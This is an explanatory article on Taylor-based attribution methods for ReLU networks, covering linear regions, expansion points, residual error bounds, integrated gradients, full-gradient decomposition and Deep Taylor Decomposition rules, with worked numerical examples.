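# Expansion points and linear regions in Taylor-based explanations of ReLU networks

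## Linear regions, Taylor expansions and relevance scores

Taylor-based explanations are methods for dividing the output of a neural network among its inputs. For example, if a network computes a score for the class "boat" from the pixels of a photograph, an explanation assigns each pixel a relevance, a number that represents how much of the score the pixel contributed. Colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap.

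The methods find these numbers with a first-order Taylor expansion. They replace the network with a linear function that agrees with it at one chosen point, the expansion point. A linear function is a sum with one term per input, so the methods can read each input's share from its term. For most functions the replacement is only approximate, but a network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space. The replacement is therefore exact if the expansion point lies in the same region as the input being explained, but may not be exact if the two lie in different regions.

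### Units that switch on and off

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias to get z, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z > 0 and off when z ≤ 0. A ReLU network stacks layers of these units, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) describe the resulting function as continuous and piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the network is a linear function plus a constant.

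Two inputs and two units are enough to see this. Let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

f = h₁ + h₂.

The unit h₁ switches between inactive and active at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and h₂ does so at the line x₁ = x₂. The two lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and divide the plane into quarters. In each quarter, f has its own formula and its own gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂.

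| Units on | Where | f(x) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | (0, 0) |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (1, 1) |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ > x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) |
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ | 2x₁ − 1 | (2, 0) |

The function f is continuous across the lines, but its gradient changes abruptly there and is undefined on the lines themselves. With three inputs the lines become planes, and with thousands of pixels they become hyperplanes, which are flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the input space.

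An input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off for that input. Once the pattern is fixed, the network has no non-linearity left, because a unit that is on passes on its sum unchanged and a unit that is off contributes nothing. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, describe how to compute the resulting slope by keeping only the rows and columns of each weight matrix that belong to active units, then multiplying the matrices together layer by layer. In the example, the units have weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the slope is the sum of the vectors whose units are on.

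The inputs that share one activation pattern form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Within one pattern, every unit's sum is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so the conditions "this unit is on" and "this unit is off" are both linear inequalities, and any set defined by a list of linear inequalities is convex. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove this for ReLU networks of any depth in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* and call such a set an activation region.

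### Several patterns, one linear region

It is tempting to identify these sets with the pieces on which the network is linear. In the two-unit example they coincide, but in deeper networks they need not. Add a second layer with a single unit,

g = max(0, 1 − h₁ − h₂),

and let g be the output of the network. The new unit switches where h₁ + h₂ = 1. That boundary follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 while only h₁ is on, turns at (1, 1) to run along x₁ = 1 while both are on, and turns again at (1, 0) to follow x₁ − x₂ = 1 where only h₂ is on. Both turns lie on the switching lines of the first layer. Hanin and Rolnick show that this is the general picture: apart from exceptional choices of weights and biases, a unit in the first layer has a flat boundary, and the boundary of a later unit bends only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

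To the right of the bent line, g is off and the output is 0, whatever the values of h₁ and h₂. Three activation patterns occur there (only h₁ on, only h₂ on, or both on), all with gradient (0, 0). Together they form one linear region, a connected set of inputs on which the network's gradient is constant.

This region is not convex. It contains the points (0, 2.5) and (0, −1.5) but not their midpoint (0, 0.5), because h₁ and h₂ are both off there and g equals 1. The gradient at the midpoint is also (0, 0), but every path from the midpoint to the right-hand side crosses a strip in which g slopes downwards, so the two flat areas count as separate linear regions. In all, the three-unit network has seven activation patterns and five linear regions.

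According to Hanin and Rolnick, activation patterns merge into one linear region when the ReLUs zero out an entire layer, or when the weights give two neighbouring patterns the same linear function. Otherwise most activation regions have their own gradient, and the number of activation regions is close to the number of linear regions. Much of the literature treats the two kinds of region as the same. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in common use in earlier papers, no two of them equivalent. Some depend on which units are active, and others only on the function the network computes. Their example network, with two inputs and six hidden units, has seven activation patterns but only three linear regions when these are defined as connected regions with a single gradient.

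Because a Taylor expansion depends on the gradient, Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, define the linear region of an input x as all points that have the same gradient as x and can be reached from x by a path that doesn't pass through a point with a different gradient. Away from the boundaries, two points with the same activation pattern are therefore in the same linear region, but points with different patterns may also share one.

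### From an expansion to relevances

The first-order Taylor expansion estimates the value of a function at x from its value and its gradient at another point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + ∇f(x̃)·(x − x̃).

The last term is a sum over the inputs. Each input adds the slope of f in its direction, measured at x̃, times the distance between x and x̃ in that direction. Taylor decomposition keeps these terms apart and takes each of them as the relevance of one input:

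R_i = ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i).

Suppose we want to explain the output of the two-unit network f at x = (2, 1), where f(x) = 3, using the expansion point x̃ = (1, 0.5). Both units are on at both points, so the points share a linear region with gradient (2, 0). The value at the expansion point is f(x̃) = 1. The relevances are R₁ = 2 · (2 − 1) = 2 and R₂ = 0 · (1 − 0.5) = 0. The expansion gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, which is exactly f(x).

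The relevances still do not fully explain the output. They add up to 2, and the remaining 1 is f(x̃), which is not assigned to any input. The relevances divide up the difference f(x) − f(x̃), so they explain why the output is higher at x than at x̃. Whether that is the comparison we want depends on x̃.

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) expand f around a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0. The constant term then vanishes, and the whole output is distributed among the inputs except for the residual, the part that the first-order expansion misses. Their example is a network that detects buildings. The root point is a copy of the photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. Subtracting it from the original leaves only the building, so only the building's pixels can receive relevance.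 A good root point removes the object and otherwise stays as close to the input x as possible, which suggests taking the nearest root.

The relevances should be conserved, meaning that they add up to the output, Σ R_i = f(x), for every input x. Expanding at a root point x̃ achieves this only if the residual is zero. For a ReLU network, the residual is guaranteed to be zero if x̃ lies in the same linear region as x, but otherwise it may or may not be zero.

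Conservation is a weak requirement, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues themselves make clear. A heatmap's scores can sum to f(x) and still be assigned to the wrong pixels. For example, a rule that spreads f(x) evenly over all pixels satisfies conservation, and so does a rule that assigns all of it to the first pixel.

This condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because a point very close to x is usually not a root of f. The same paper considers the extreme case, where x̃ is an infinitesimal step from x in the direction in which f falls fastest. For almost every x, such a point lies in the same linear region as x, but f(x̃) is almost equal to f(x). The constant term then accounts for nearly all of the output, and the inputs receive only tiny scores proportional to the squared partial derivatives. This is sensitivity analysis, an older method that measures which small changes to the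 input would change the output.

The two-unit network shows the same tension. Where both units are on, f is the sum of two positive numbers, so the region of (2, 1) contains no root. Its boundary contains one, at the corner (0.5, 0.5). The gradient does not exist there, so one has to use the slope (2, 0) from the region that contains x. That gives R₁ = 2 · 1.5 = 3 and R₂ = 0, which add up to the output of 3. Any root inside the quarter where both units are off, such as (0, 0.5), has the gradient (0, 0), so an expansion around it assigns no relevance to either input.

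### Gradient×input

The simplest explanation of this kind does not search for an expansion point. Gradient×input multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it, measured at the input x itself:

R_i = ∂f/∂x_i(x) · x_i.

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret gradient × input as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The gradient is evaluated at x, and the all-zero input is the reference point.

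For f at (2, 1), the method yields relevances of 2 · 2 = 4 and 0 · 1 = 0, which sum to 4, while the output is 3. The difference comes from the bias of h₁, the constant −1, which multiplies no input and so appears in no relevance. Any Taylor-based method has to deal with such constants. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), which applies these ideas to networks with several kinds of sensor, counts the treatment of the bias as one of two core design choices, along with the choice of the expansion point.

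Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, explain why the problem disappears without biases. If every bias is zero, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every unit's sum by t, in every layer. No sum changes sign, so no unit switches on or off, and f(tx) = t·f(x). Shrinking x towards the origin along a straight line therefore keeps it in the same linear region, while the output shrinks to zero. This makes the origin a root point. Expanding there with the region's gradient gives the formula for gradient×input, and the relevances add up to f(x) exactly. For example, without the −1 in h₁, the output at (2, 1) becomes 3 + 1 = 4, and the relevances are still 4 and 0.

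This result covers only networks without biases, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that biases are often non-zero in practice. With the bias restored, h₁ is off at the origin and on at (2, 1), so the straight line between the two points crosses a boundary between linear regions and the argument no longer applies.

Other methods in the family use different reference points. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) distinguishes methods that use zero as the reference value from methods that can be interpreted as using a root. In either case, the expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if x̃ lies in the linear region of x.

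Montavon and colleagues based Deep Taylor Decomposition (presented in 2015, journal version in 2017) on expansions of this kind. They applied the expansions one unit at a time, from the output back to the input, because a root of a whole network is hard to find. In 2022 Sixt and Landgraf reported that, in a small random network, the points chosen by the method's rules often lie in a different linear region from the input.

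## What Taylor's theorem requires, and the error when the regions differ

When the expansion point and the input lie in different linear regions of a ReLU network, the error of the first-order formula is a short sum that depends on how much and how early the gradient changes between the two points.

### The condition in the theorem

The first-order version of Taylor's theorem applies if some open convex set contains both x and x̃, and if f has continuous partial derivatives everywhere on that set. ("Open" means that neither point lies on the edge of the set.) Then, with d = x − x̃,

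f(x) = f(x̃) + ∇f(x̃)·d + r,

r = ∫₀¹ [∇f(x̃ + t·d) − ∇f(x̃)]·d dt.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x̃ + t·d moves along the straight segment from x̃ to x. The residual r adds up how far the gradient along this segment departs from the gradient at x̃. Sixt and Landgraf base their analysis on this theorem, although their printed remainder mistakenly subtracts the gradient at x instead of the gradient at x̃.

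The condition alone does not make the residual zero. The function z² satisfies it everywhere, but its first-order expansion is exact only at the expansion point. A ReLU network's gradient takes only finitely many values, and a continuous gradient cannot jump between them, so the gradient is constant on any convex set where it is continuous. The bracket in the integral is then zero, and so is r. Any two points with the same activation pattern satisfy the condition, provided neither lies on a boundary, because the set of inputs with that pattern is convex.

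A linear region need not be convex, so the straight segment between two of its points may leave it. The first-order formula still holds because, by definition, some path inside the region joins the two points. The gradient has the same value g all along that path, so f changes by g·(x − x̃) whatever the path's shape. In the three-unit network from the previous section, an expansion around (0, 2.5) gives the correct output of 0 at (0, −1.5), even though the output rises to 1 along the straight segment between them.

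The expansion can be wrong even when the gradients at the two points are equal, if no path within one linear region connects them. For example, the midpoint (0, 0.5) has the same gradient as (0, 2.5) but lies in a separate region, and an expansion around it predicts 1 at (0, 2.5), where the output is 0.

Descriptions of Taylor-based methods often leave this condition out. For example, *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) states that the first-order term is sufficient because the higher-order terms become zero with ReLU. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist, but the error comes from the kinks between regions, where the derivatives do not exist. A series computed at x̃ contains no information about kinks elsewhere.

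### Expansion points on a boundary

Root points often lie on a boundary. For instance, max(0, x₁ + x₂) is positive on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and zero on the other, so the nearest root to any input with a positive output is on the line. The theorem does not apply there, so one takes the gradient from the region that the segment enters as it leaves x̃, as at the corner root of the two-unit network. If x is in the same region, the expansion is exact, because the region's linear formula holds everywhere inside it and, since f is continuous, on its edge too.

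For max(0, x₁ + x₂), the gradient from the other side is instead (0, 0), which assigns no relevance to either input. A computation can use this gradient by accident. Lim and colleagues, for example, follow the common convention of counting a unit as off when its sum is exactly zero, so the gradient at a root on the line is (0, 0).

### A formula for the residual

Suppose the segment from x̃ to x crosses boundaries at the fractions t₁ < t₂ < … < tₘ of its length. Call the gradient before the first crossing g₀ and the gradient after the k-th crossing gₖ. Between crossings the network is linear, so its output changes at the steady rate gₖ·d as t increases. With t₀ = 0 and tₘ₊₁ = 1, the total change is

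f(x) − f(x̃) = Σₖ (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ) gₖ·d.

The expansion around x̃ predicts a change of g₀·d, as though g₀ applied all the way. Each jump from gₖ₋₁ to gₖ makes this prediction wrong from the crossing onwards, that is, for the remaining fraction 1 − tₖ of the segment. Adding up the jumps gives the residual:

r = Σₖ (1 − tₖ)(gₖ − gₖ₋₁)·d.

The same jump therefore contributes almost in full to the error if it occurs just after x̃, but hardly at all if it occurs just before x. If one uses the gradient at x instead, as gradient×input does, the error becomes −Σₖ tₖ(gₖ − gₖ₋₁)·d, which gives the most weight to jumps near x.

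Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, describe how to find the crossings. Their toy example is a loan-approval network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars). Its two units compute the sums

−1.7·age + income + 3 and 2·age − 1.3·income + 3.

As the person goes from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50, the first sum rises from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. The second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along. In general, a sum that goes from a to b crosses zero at the fraction a/(a − b). In a deeper network, the sums in the second layer are linear between the crossings of the first layer, so the same calculation works inside each piece, and this repeats for each later layer up to the output.

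### When the errors cancel

The residual can be zero even though the gradient changes along the way. Take the function

f(z) = max(0, z − 1) − 3·max(0, z − 3)

and expand it around z̃ = 0, where its value and slope are both 0. The expansion predicts 0 everywhere. At z = 4 this is correct, because f(4) = 3 − 3 = 0, but the slope there is −2. The first jump contributes (1 − ¼)·1·4 = 3 to the residual, and the second contributes (1 − ¾)·(−3)·4 = −3. A shared region is thus sufficient for an exact expansion but not necessary, and relevances that add up correctly do not prove that the points share a region.

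A small change in the input breaks such cancellations. At z = 4.1, the function is −0.2 but the prediction is still 0. More generally, if the expansion around a fixed x̃ is exact throughout some neighbourhood of x, the gradient in that neighbourhood must equal the gradient at x̃.

A cancellation also takes at least two jumps, unless the segment passes exactly through a corner where several boundaries meet. When two regions meet along a flat boundary, their linear formulas agree there, so their gradients can differ only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A segment that crosses the boundary moves partly in that direction, so if the gradients differ, the output's rate of change along the segment also changes, and a single crossing always leaves an error.

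### How large the error can be

Sixt and Landgraf write that the approximation error for a ReLU network "cannot be bounded" if the expansion point lies outside the input's linear region, because the gradient there may be very different. Taken literally, this is false, because a ReLU network is Lipschitz continuous. That is, some constant L satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, where ‖·‖ denotes length. The smallest such L is the length of the longest gradient in any region, which is finite because there are finitely many regions.

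The bound follows in two steps. The true change f(x) − f(x̃) is at most L‖d‖ in size. The predicted change g₀·d is also at most L‖d‖, because no gradient is longer than L. The residual is the difference between the two, so

|r| ≤ 2L‖d‖.

The factor 2 cannot be reduced. The function |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z) has L = 1. Its expansion around a point just below zero, where the slope is −1, gives −1 at z = 1. The true value is 1, so the error is 2 over a distance slightly greater than 1.

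Sixt and Landgraf's statement is correct in the weaker sense that the gradient at x̃ and the distance to x do not bound the error unless one also knows how steep the network is elsewhere. For example, the function c·max(0, z − 1) has value 0 and slope 0 at z̃ = 0 for every c, but the error at z = 2 is c, which can be arbitrarily large.

Even when L is known, the bound is little help for explanations. If x̃ is a root point, then f(x̃) = 0, so f(x) is at most L‖d‖, and the bound is always at least twice as large as the output being explained. A useful guarantee must come from the gradients along the segment. If they are all within distance D of g₀, the residual is at most (1 − t₁)·D·‖d‖, because the gradient is g₀ until the first crossing.

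### A worked example

Let

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1)

and take the input x = (2, 1), where f = 3 + 2 = 5. The origin is a root point. It lies on the boundary of the first unit, and on the input's side of that boundary the first unit is on and the second is off, so the gradient is (1, 1).

The segment from the origin to x consists of the points (2t, t). The second unit switches on when 2t = 1, halfway along, and from there on the gradient is (3, 1). The average gradient along the segment is therefore (2, 1). Multiplying the inputs by each of these three gradients gives three explanations:

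| Gradient used | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Sum | Output minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the origin, (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| at the input, (3, 1) | 6 | 1 | 7 | −2 |
| average along the segment, (2, 1) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The second unit is off at the origin, so the expansion around that point omits it. The residual formula has a single term, (1 − ½)·(2, 0)·(2, 1) = 2, which is the second unit's entire contribution to the output.

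Gradient×input makes the opposite mistake. It applies the steeper slope of 3 to the whole distance that x₁ travels, although the slope is 3 only in the second half, so its result is 2 too high. This excess equals the size of the bias contribution, which gradient×input leaves out. The second unit's constant of −1, multiplied by its outgoing weight of 2, lowers the output by 2.

The average gradient weights each slope by the distance over which it applies, so there is no error. All three methods give the same result for x₂, because the slope with respect to x₂ is 1 along the entire segment.

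The longest gradient of this network is (3, 1), so L = √10. With a distance of √5, the general bound on the error is about 14.1, almost three times the output. The bound based on the gradients along the segment is ½·2·√5, or about 2.2, close to the actual error of 2.

### Integrated gradients

Averaging the gradient along a straight line is the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who call it integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and the share of input i is

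(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

They motivate the method with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient×input assigns 0 to the only input, even though the output has risen by 1. An expansion around the baseline x′ = 0 assigns too much, because the slope there is 1 and the attribution is therefore 2. The average slope between x = 0 and x = 2 is ½, which gives the correct attribution of 1.

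Integrated gradients are complete, meaning the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues derived this for functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that these assumptions are too weak. A standard counterexample is Cantor's staircase, which rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for Lipschitz functions that are differentiable at almost every point of the path.

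The second condition fails when the path runs along a boundary. If the function is max(x₁, x₂) and x₁ = x₂ along the path, the gradient is (1, 0) on one side of the path and (0, 1) on the other. The shares have the same sum with either gradient, but the first gives all the credit to x₁ and the second gives it all to x₂.

The exact calculation requires finding every crossing on the path. The gradient is constant on each piece between crossings, so the integral reduces to a finite sum with one gradient per piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur show that the number of pieces grows at most like nˡ for l layers of n ReLUs each. In practice, most units do not switch along a given line, and their algorithm often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

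The usual procedure samples the gradient at regular intervals instead, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 samples. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared sampled and exact values on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Even when they used enough samples for the shares to add up approximately to f(x) − f(x′), as recommended, the sampled shares had an average relative error of 25 to 45%. So a nearly correct total is poor evidence that the individual shares are correct. They also found that the trapezoidal rule, which weights the samples differently, gave much more accurate shares with fewer samples.

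The baseline affects the result even when the calculation is exact. In the worked example, the baseline (0, 1) gives shares of 4 and 0. The second share is 0 because the second input has the same value in the baseline. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a black baseline gives zero to every black pixel, which is a problem if the network is supposed to recognise a blackbird. Other researchers have tried averaging over a black and a white baseline, blurred or noisy images, and images from the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution needs some baseline because, like blame, it compares an outcome with what happens when the cause is absent.

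The attribution also depends on the path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is the smaller, so it receives the full change in output, which is 1. If x₁ changes first and x₂ second, the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₂ receives everything. Averaging over the two possible orders gives ½ each. All three attributions are complete. The straight segment crosses no region boundary, so the single-gradient expansion is exact, but the split between the inputs is still open to dispute.

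Two claims by Sundararajan and colleagues do not hold as stated. The first is that only path methods have a certain list of desirable properties. This claim relies on a theorem about sharing costs in economics, and Lundstrom and colleagues observe that the theorem assumes the function never decreases, which is not true of neural networks. They recover the claim by adding the requirement that no input's share may be negative if the function does not decrease on the way from the baseline to the input. The second claim is that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lerma and Lucas constructed curved paths that also do this, although they still consider the straight line the simplest choice.

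Finally, the shares can be unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLUs, integrated gradients may fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input. For example, for the function max(x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁) with the origin as baseline, the input (1, 0.99) has shares of 1 and −0.99, while the input (0.99, 1) has shares of −0.99 and 1. Both shares change sign even though the two inputs are almost identical and their outputs are equal.

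### Full-gradient decomposition

Another exact method needs neither a baseline nor a path. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, keep the gradient at the input and give the biases their own shares:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ·∂f/∂bⱼ,

where bⱼ is the bias of unit j. The proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, and for such networks gradient×input adds up to the output exactly. In the worked example, the inputs receive 6 and 1 and the second unit's bias receives −1·2 = −2, for a total of 5.

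The drawback is that part of the output is not attributed to any input. For the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x, while the full-gradient decomposition assigns it to the constant at the front of the formula and gives x nothing. Both are exact, but integrated gradients describe how the output changed between two inputs, and the full-gradient decomposition describes which parts of the network's current linear formula produce the output.

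The bias shares can be too important to ignore, because they depend on which units are on and so carry information about the input. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a finding that a model using only its bias term still classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing. Srinivas and Fleuret add that many biases are implicit, such as the running averages in batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals. They often found these implicit biases to be much larger than the explicit ones in practical networks.

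A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position of an image, so its bias shares form an image of their own. To make their FullGrad heatmap, Srinivas and Fleuret take the absolute value of each such image, rescale it, enlarge it to the size of the input and add up the results. They leave out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position. These steps make the result inexact; in the worked example, taking absolute values alone would change the total of 6, 1 and −2 from 5 to 9.

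Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that, in general, no heatmap can be both constant within each linear region and complete. Completeness here has the broad sense that one can recover the output (or its difference from the output at a baseline) from the map and the input. For an input with D components, a region's linear formula has D slopes and one constant, but a heatmap has only D numbers. Two different formulas must therefore share a heatmap, and no one can tell from it which output is correct. (Strictly, this argument requires the heatmap to depend continuously on the formula, since a discontinuous code could encode D + 1 numbers in D.) The proof allows exceptions for networks without biases and for an input and baseline in the same linear region. In the second case the constants cancel, and a first-order expansion is exact.

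Integrated gradients are complete, so they must vary within a region. The example that Srinivas and Fleuret give of this uses a discontinuous function, which no ReLU network can compute, but the continuous function

x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₂ − 1)

leads to the same numbers. Wherever both inputs exceed 1, its gradient is (3, 1). With the origin as baseline, the shares are 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking of the inputs reverses within a single region, because the shares still include the stretch near the origin where x₂ had the steeper slope.

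### Averaging over regions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, do not require completeness. They argue that the usual requirements force all methods towards gradient×input. Their proof covers twice-differentiable functions and attributions that are complete, linear in the function, and zero for inputs that never affect its output. Such an attribution equals the slopes at some chosen point times the distances from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further stability condition, the remainder is at most a multiple of the function's greatest curvature.

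They propose extending this result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks. However, the more closely a smooth curve follows a kink, the greater its curvature, so the bound is no longer informative. In the worked example, integrated gradients meet the three main requirements and still assign 4 to x₁, while gradient×input assigns 6.

Their own method starts from a choice of weights. For each input j, the user chooses a measure μⱼ, which assigns a weight to every part of the input space and may depend on the x being explained. The share of input j is the integral of the network's output under these weights. For a ReLU network this becomes a sum over the linear regions P:

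φⱼ = Σ_P μⱼ(P)·(a_P·m_P + b_P).

Here a_P and b_P are the gradient and constant of the region, and m_P is its centre of mass under the chosen weights. The formula uses each gradient only within its own region, so there can be no mismatch.

One natural choice keeps input j at its actual value and averages uniformly over the other inputs. In the worked example, both inputs range from 0 to 2. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the range from 0 to 1, which changes only the scale. For x₁, the weights lie on the line x₁ = 2, where both units are on. The centre of mass is (2, 1), and the share is 5. For x₂, the weights lie on the line x₂ = 1, half on each side of x₁ = 1. The centres of the two halves are (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 1), with outputs of 1.5 and 3.5, so the share is their average, 2.5.

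The two shares add up to 7.5, but the output is 5. Each share is the average output with one input held fixed, so the shares need not sum to the output at x. A different measure would give different shares. For a large network, the sum contains too many regions to list, so Taimeskhanov and Garreau's software estimates the integral from random samples or on a grid.

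## How Deep Taylor Decomposition chooses its expansion points

Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) expands the relevance of one unit at a time in terms of the units directly below it, so each unit has its own expansion point. A short formula gives a root of a single ReLU unit, whereas finding a root of a whole network takes a search.

### Why DTD works layer by layer

Montavon and colleagues treat finding the nearest root of a whole network as an optimisation problem. Each step evaluates the network and its gradient, which is slow for large networks. The problem is also not convex in general, so the search may miss the nearest root.

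A root close to x may still be useless as an expansion point if it doesn't resemble real data. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that an input space with many dimensions contains many reachable roots, but only a few that are close to x and also resemble real data. For example, a change too faint to see may bring the score for "boat" down to zero. The altered photograph is then a root very close to x, but its difference from x is a pattern that means nothing to a person. In a network without biases, the origin is always a root, but Samek and colleagues object that it is usually far from x and causes spurious negative relevances.

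The gradient is also a problem because in deep networks it can change sharply between neighbouring inputs even where the output hardly changes. Montavon and colleagues show this in their 2017 tutorial with a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Gradient×input gives all the relevance to the larger number, even if it is only slightly larger. DTD assigns x₁ − x₂/2 to x₁ and x₂/2 to x₂ when x₁ is larger, with the roles swapped when x₂ is larger. The relevances therefore change without a jump and are equal when x₁ = x₂. Sixt and Landgraf suspect that a more general cause of these difficulties is that linear regions are tiny and confine the valid expansion points to a small neighbourhood of x.

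In the original experiments, Montavon and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden ReLUs on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. The network had to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 if neither was. For the whole-network expansion, they accepted the nearest point at which the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The resulting relevances did not account for a large fraction of the output, and in a deeper network the heatmaps were also noisy. DTD's relevances added up to the output, as its rules guarantee.

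DTD instead uses divide and conquer. The function that links two neighbouring layers is much simpler than the whole network, so its roots should be easier to find. Sixt and Landgraf consider this motivation vague. They contrast it with Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for sharing a gain among players. Shapley values are the only scheme that satisfies a certain list of four axioms, and DTD has no comparable result.

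### The root of a single unit

Take a unit j with output h_j = max(0, w_j·x + b_j), and suppose it is on at x. To find a root, choose a direction v_j and move from x to x − t·v_j. The unit's sum changes from w_j·x + b_j to w_j·x + b_j − t·(w_j·v_j), which is zero when t = (w_j·x + b_j)/(w_j·v_j). The root point is therefore

x̃ = x − [(w_j·x + b_j)/(w_j·v_j)] v_j.

This works for every direction except those parallel to the unit's boundary, where w_j·v_j = 0. If the unit is off, x is already a root and there is no relevance to pass on.

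The root lies on the unit's boundary, so the gradient again comes from the active side, where it is w_j. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, describe the same choice as a root inside the unit's "active set" with an output close to zero. Let w_i and v_i be the i-th entries of w_j and v_j. The relevance that input i receives from the unit is then

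R_i = w_i·(x_i − x̃_i) = [w_i v_i / (w_j·v_j)]·h_j.

The fractions in square brackets add up to 1 for any v_j, so the relevances always add up to h_j and we cannot use conservation to choose a direction.

The simplest choice is v_j = w_j, which gives the nearest root. Each input then receives a share proportional to its squared weight, hence the name w²-rule. Montavon and colleagues recommend this rule for inputs that can take any real value.

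A hidden layer's inputs are the outputs of other ReLUs, so they cannot be negative, but the nearest root may have negative coordinates. The z⁺-rule avoids this by setting v_i = x_i for inputs with positive weights and v_i = 0 for the rest. This lowers the inputs that excite the unit and leaves the inputs that inhibit it unchanged. If the exciting inputs reached zero, only inhibition and the bias would remain, so as long as the bias is not positive, the unit must switch off somewhere along the way, at a point with no negative coordinates. Each input's share is proportional to x_i w_i⁺, where w_i⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

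Pixel values have a lower and an upper limit. For these, Montavon and colleagues propose the zᴮ-rule, which moves excitatory inputs towards their lower limit and inhibitory inputs towards their upper limit.

The γ-rule, from a 2019 overview by Montavon and other researchers, moves every input towards zero but moves inputs with positive weights faster. Its direction is v_i = (1 + γ)x_i where the weight is positive and v_i = x_i where it is negative. This direction comes from Sixt and Landgraf's pseudocode; the formula in their main text seems to contain a misprint. With γ = 0, the root is the point where the unit switches off on the straight line from x to the origin. As γ grows, the result approaches that of the z⁺-rule.

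LRP-0 takes the origin as the expansion point instead of looking for a root, but it uses the gradient from the active side, so its relevances for h_j are w_i x_i. For a whole ReLU network, this gives the same result as gradient×input. A variant, LRP-ε, adds a small number to a denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero.

As an example, take the unit h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) at x = (2, 1), where h = 2:

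| Rule | Direction | Expansion point | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (2, −1) | (1.2, 1.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| zᴮ, inputs from 0 to 3 | (2, −2) | (1.33, 1.67) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| z⁺ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (0.86, 0.71) | 2.29 | −0.29 | 2 |
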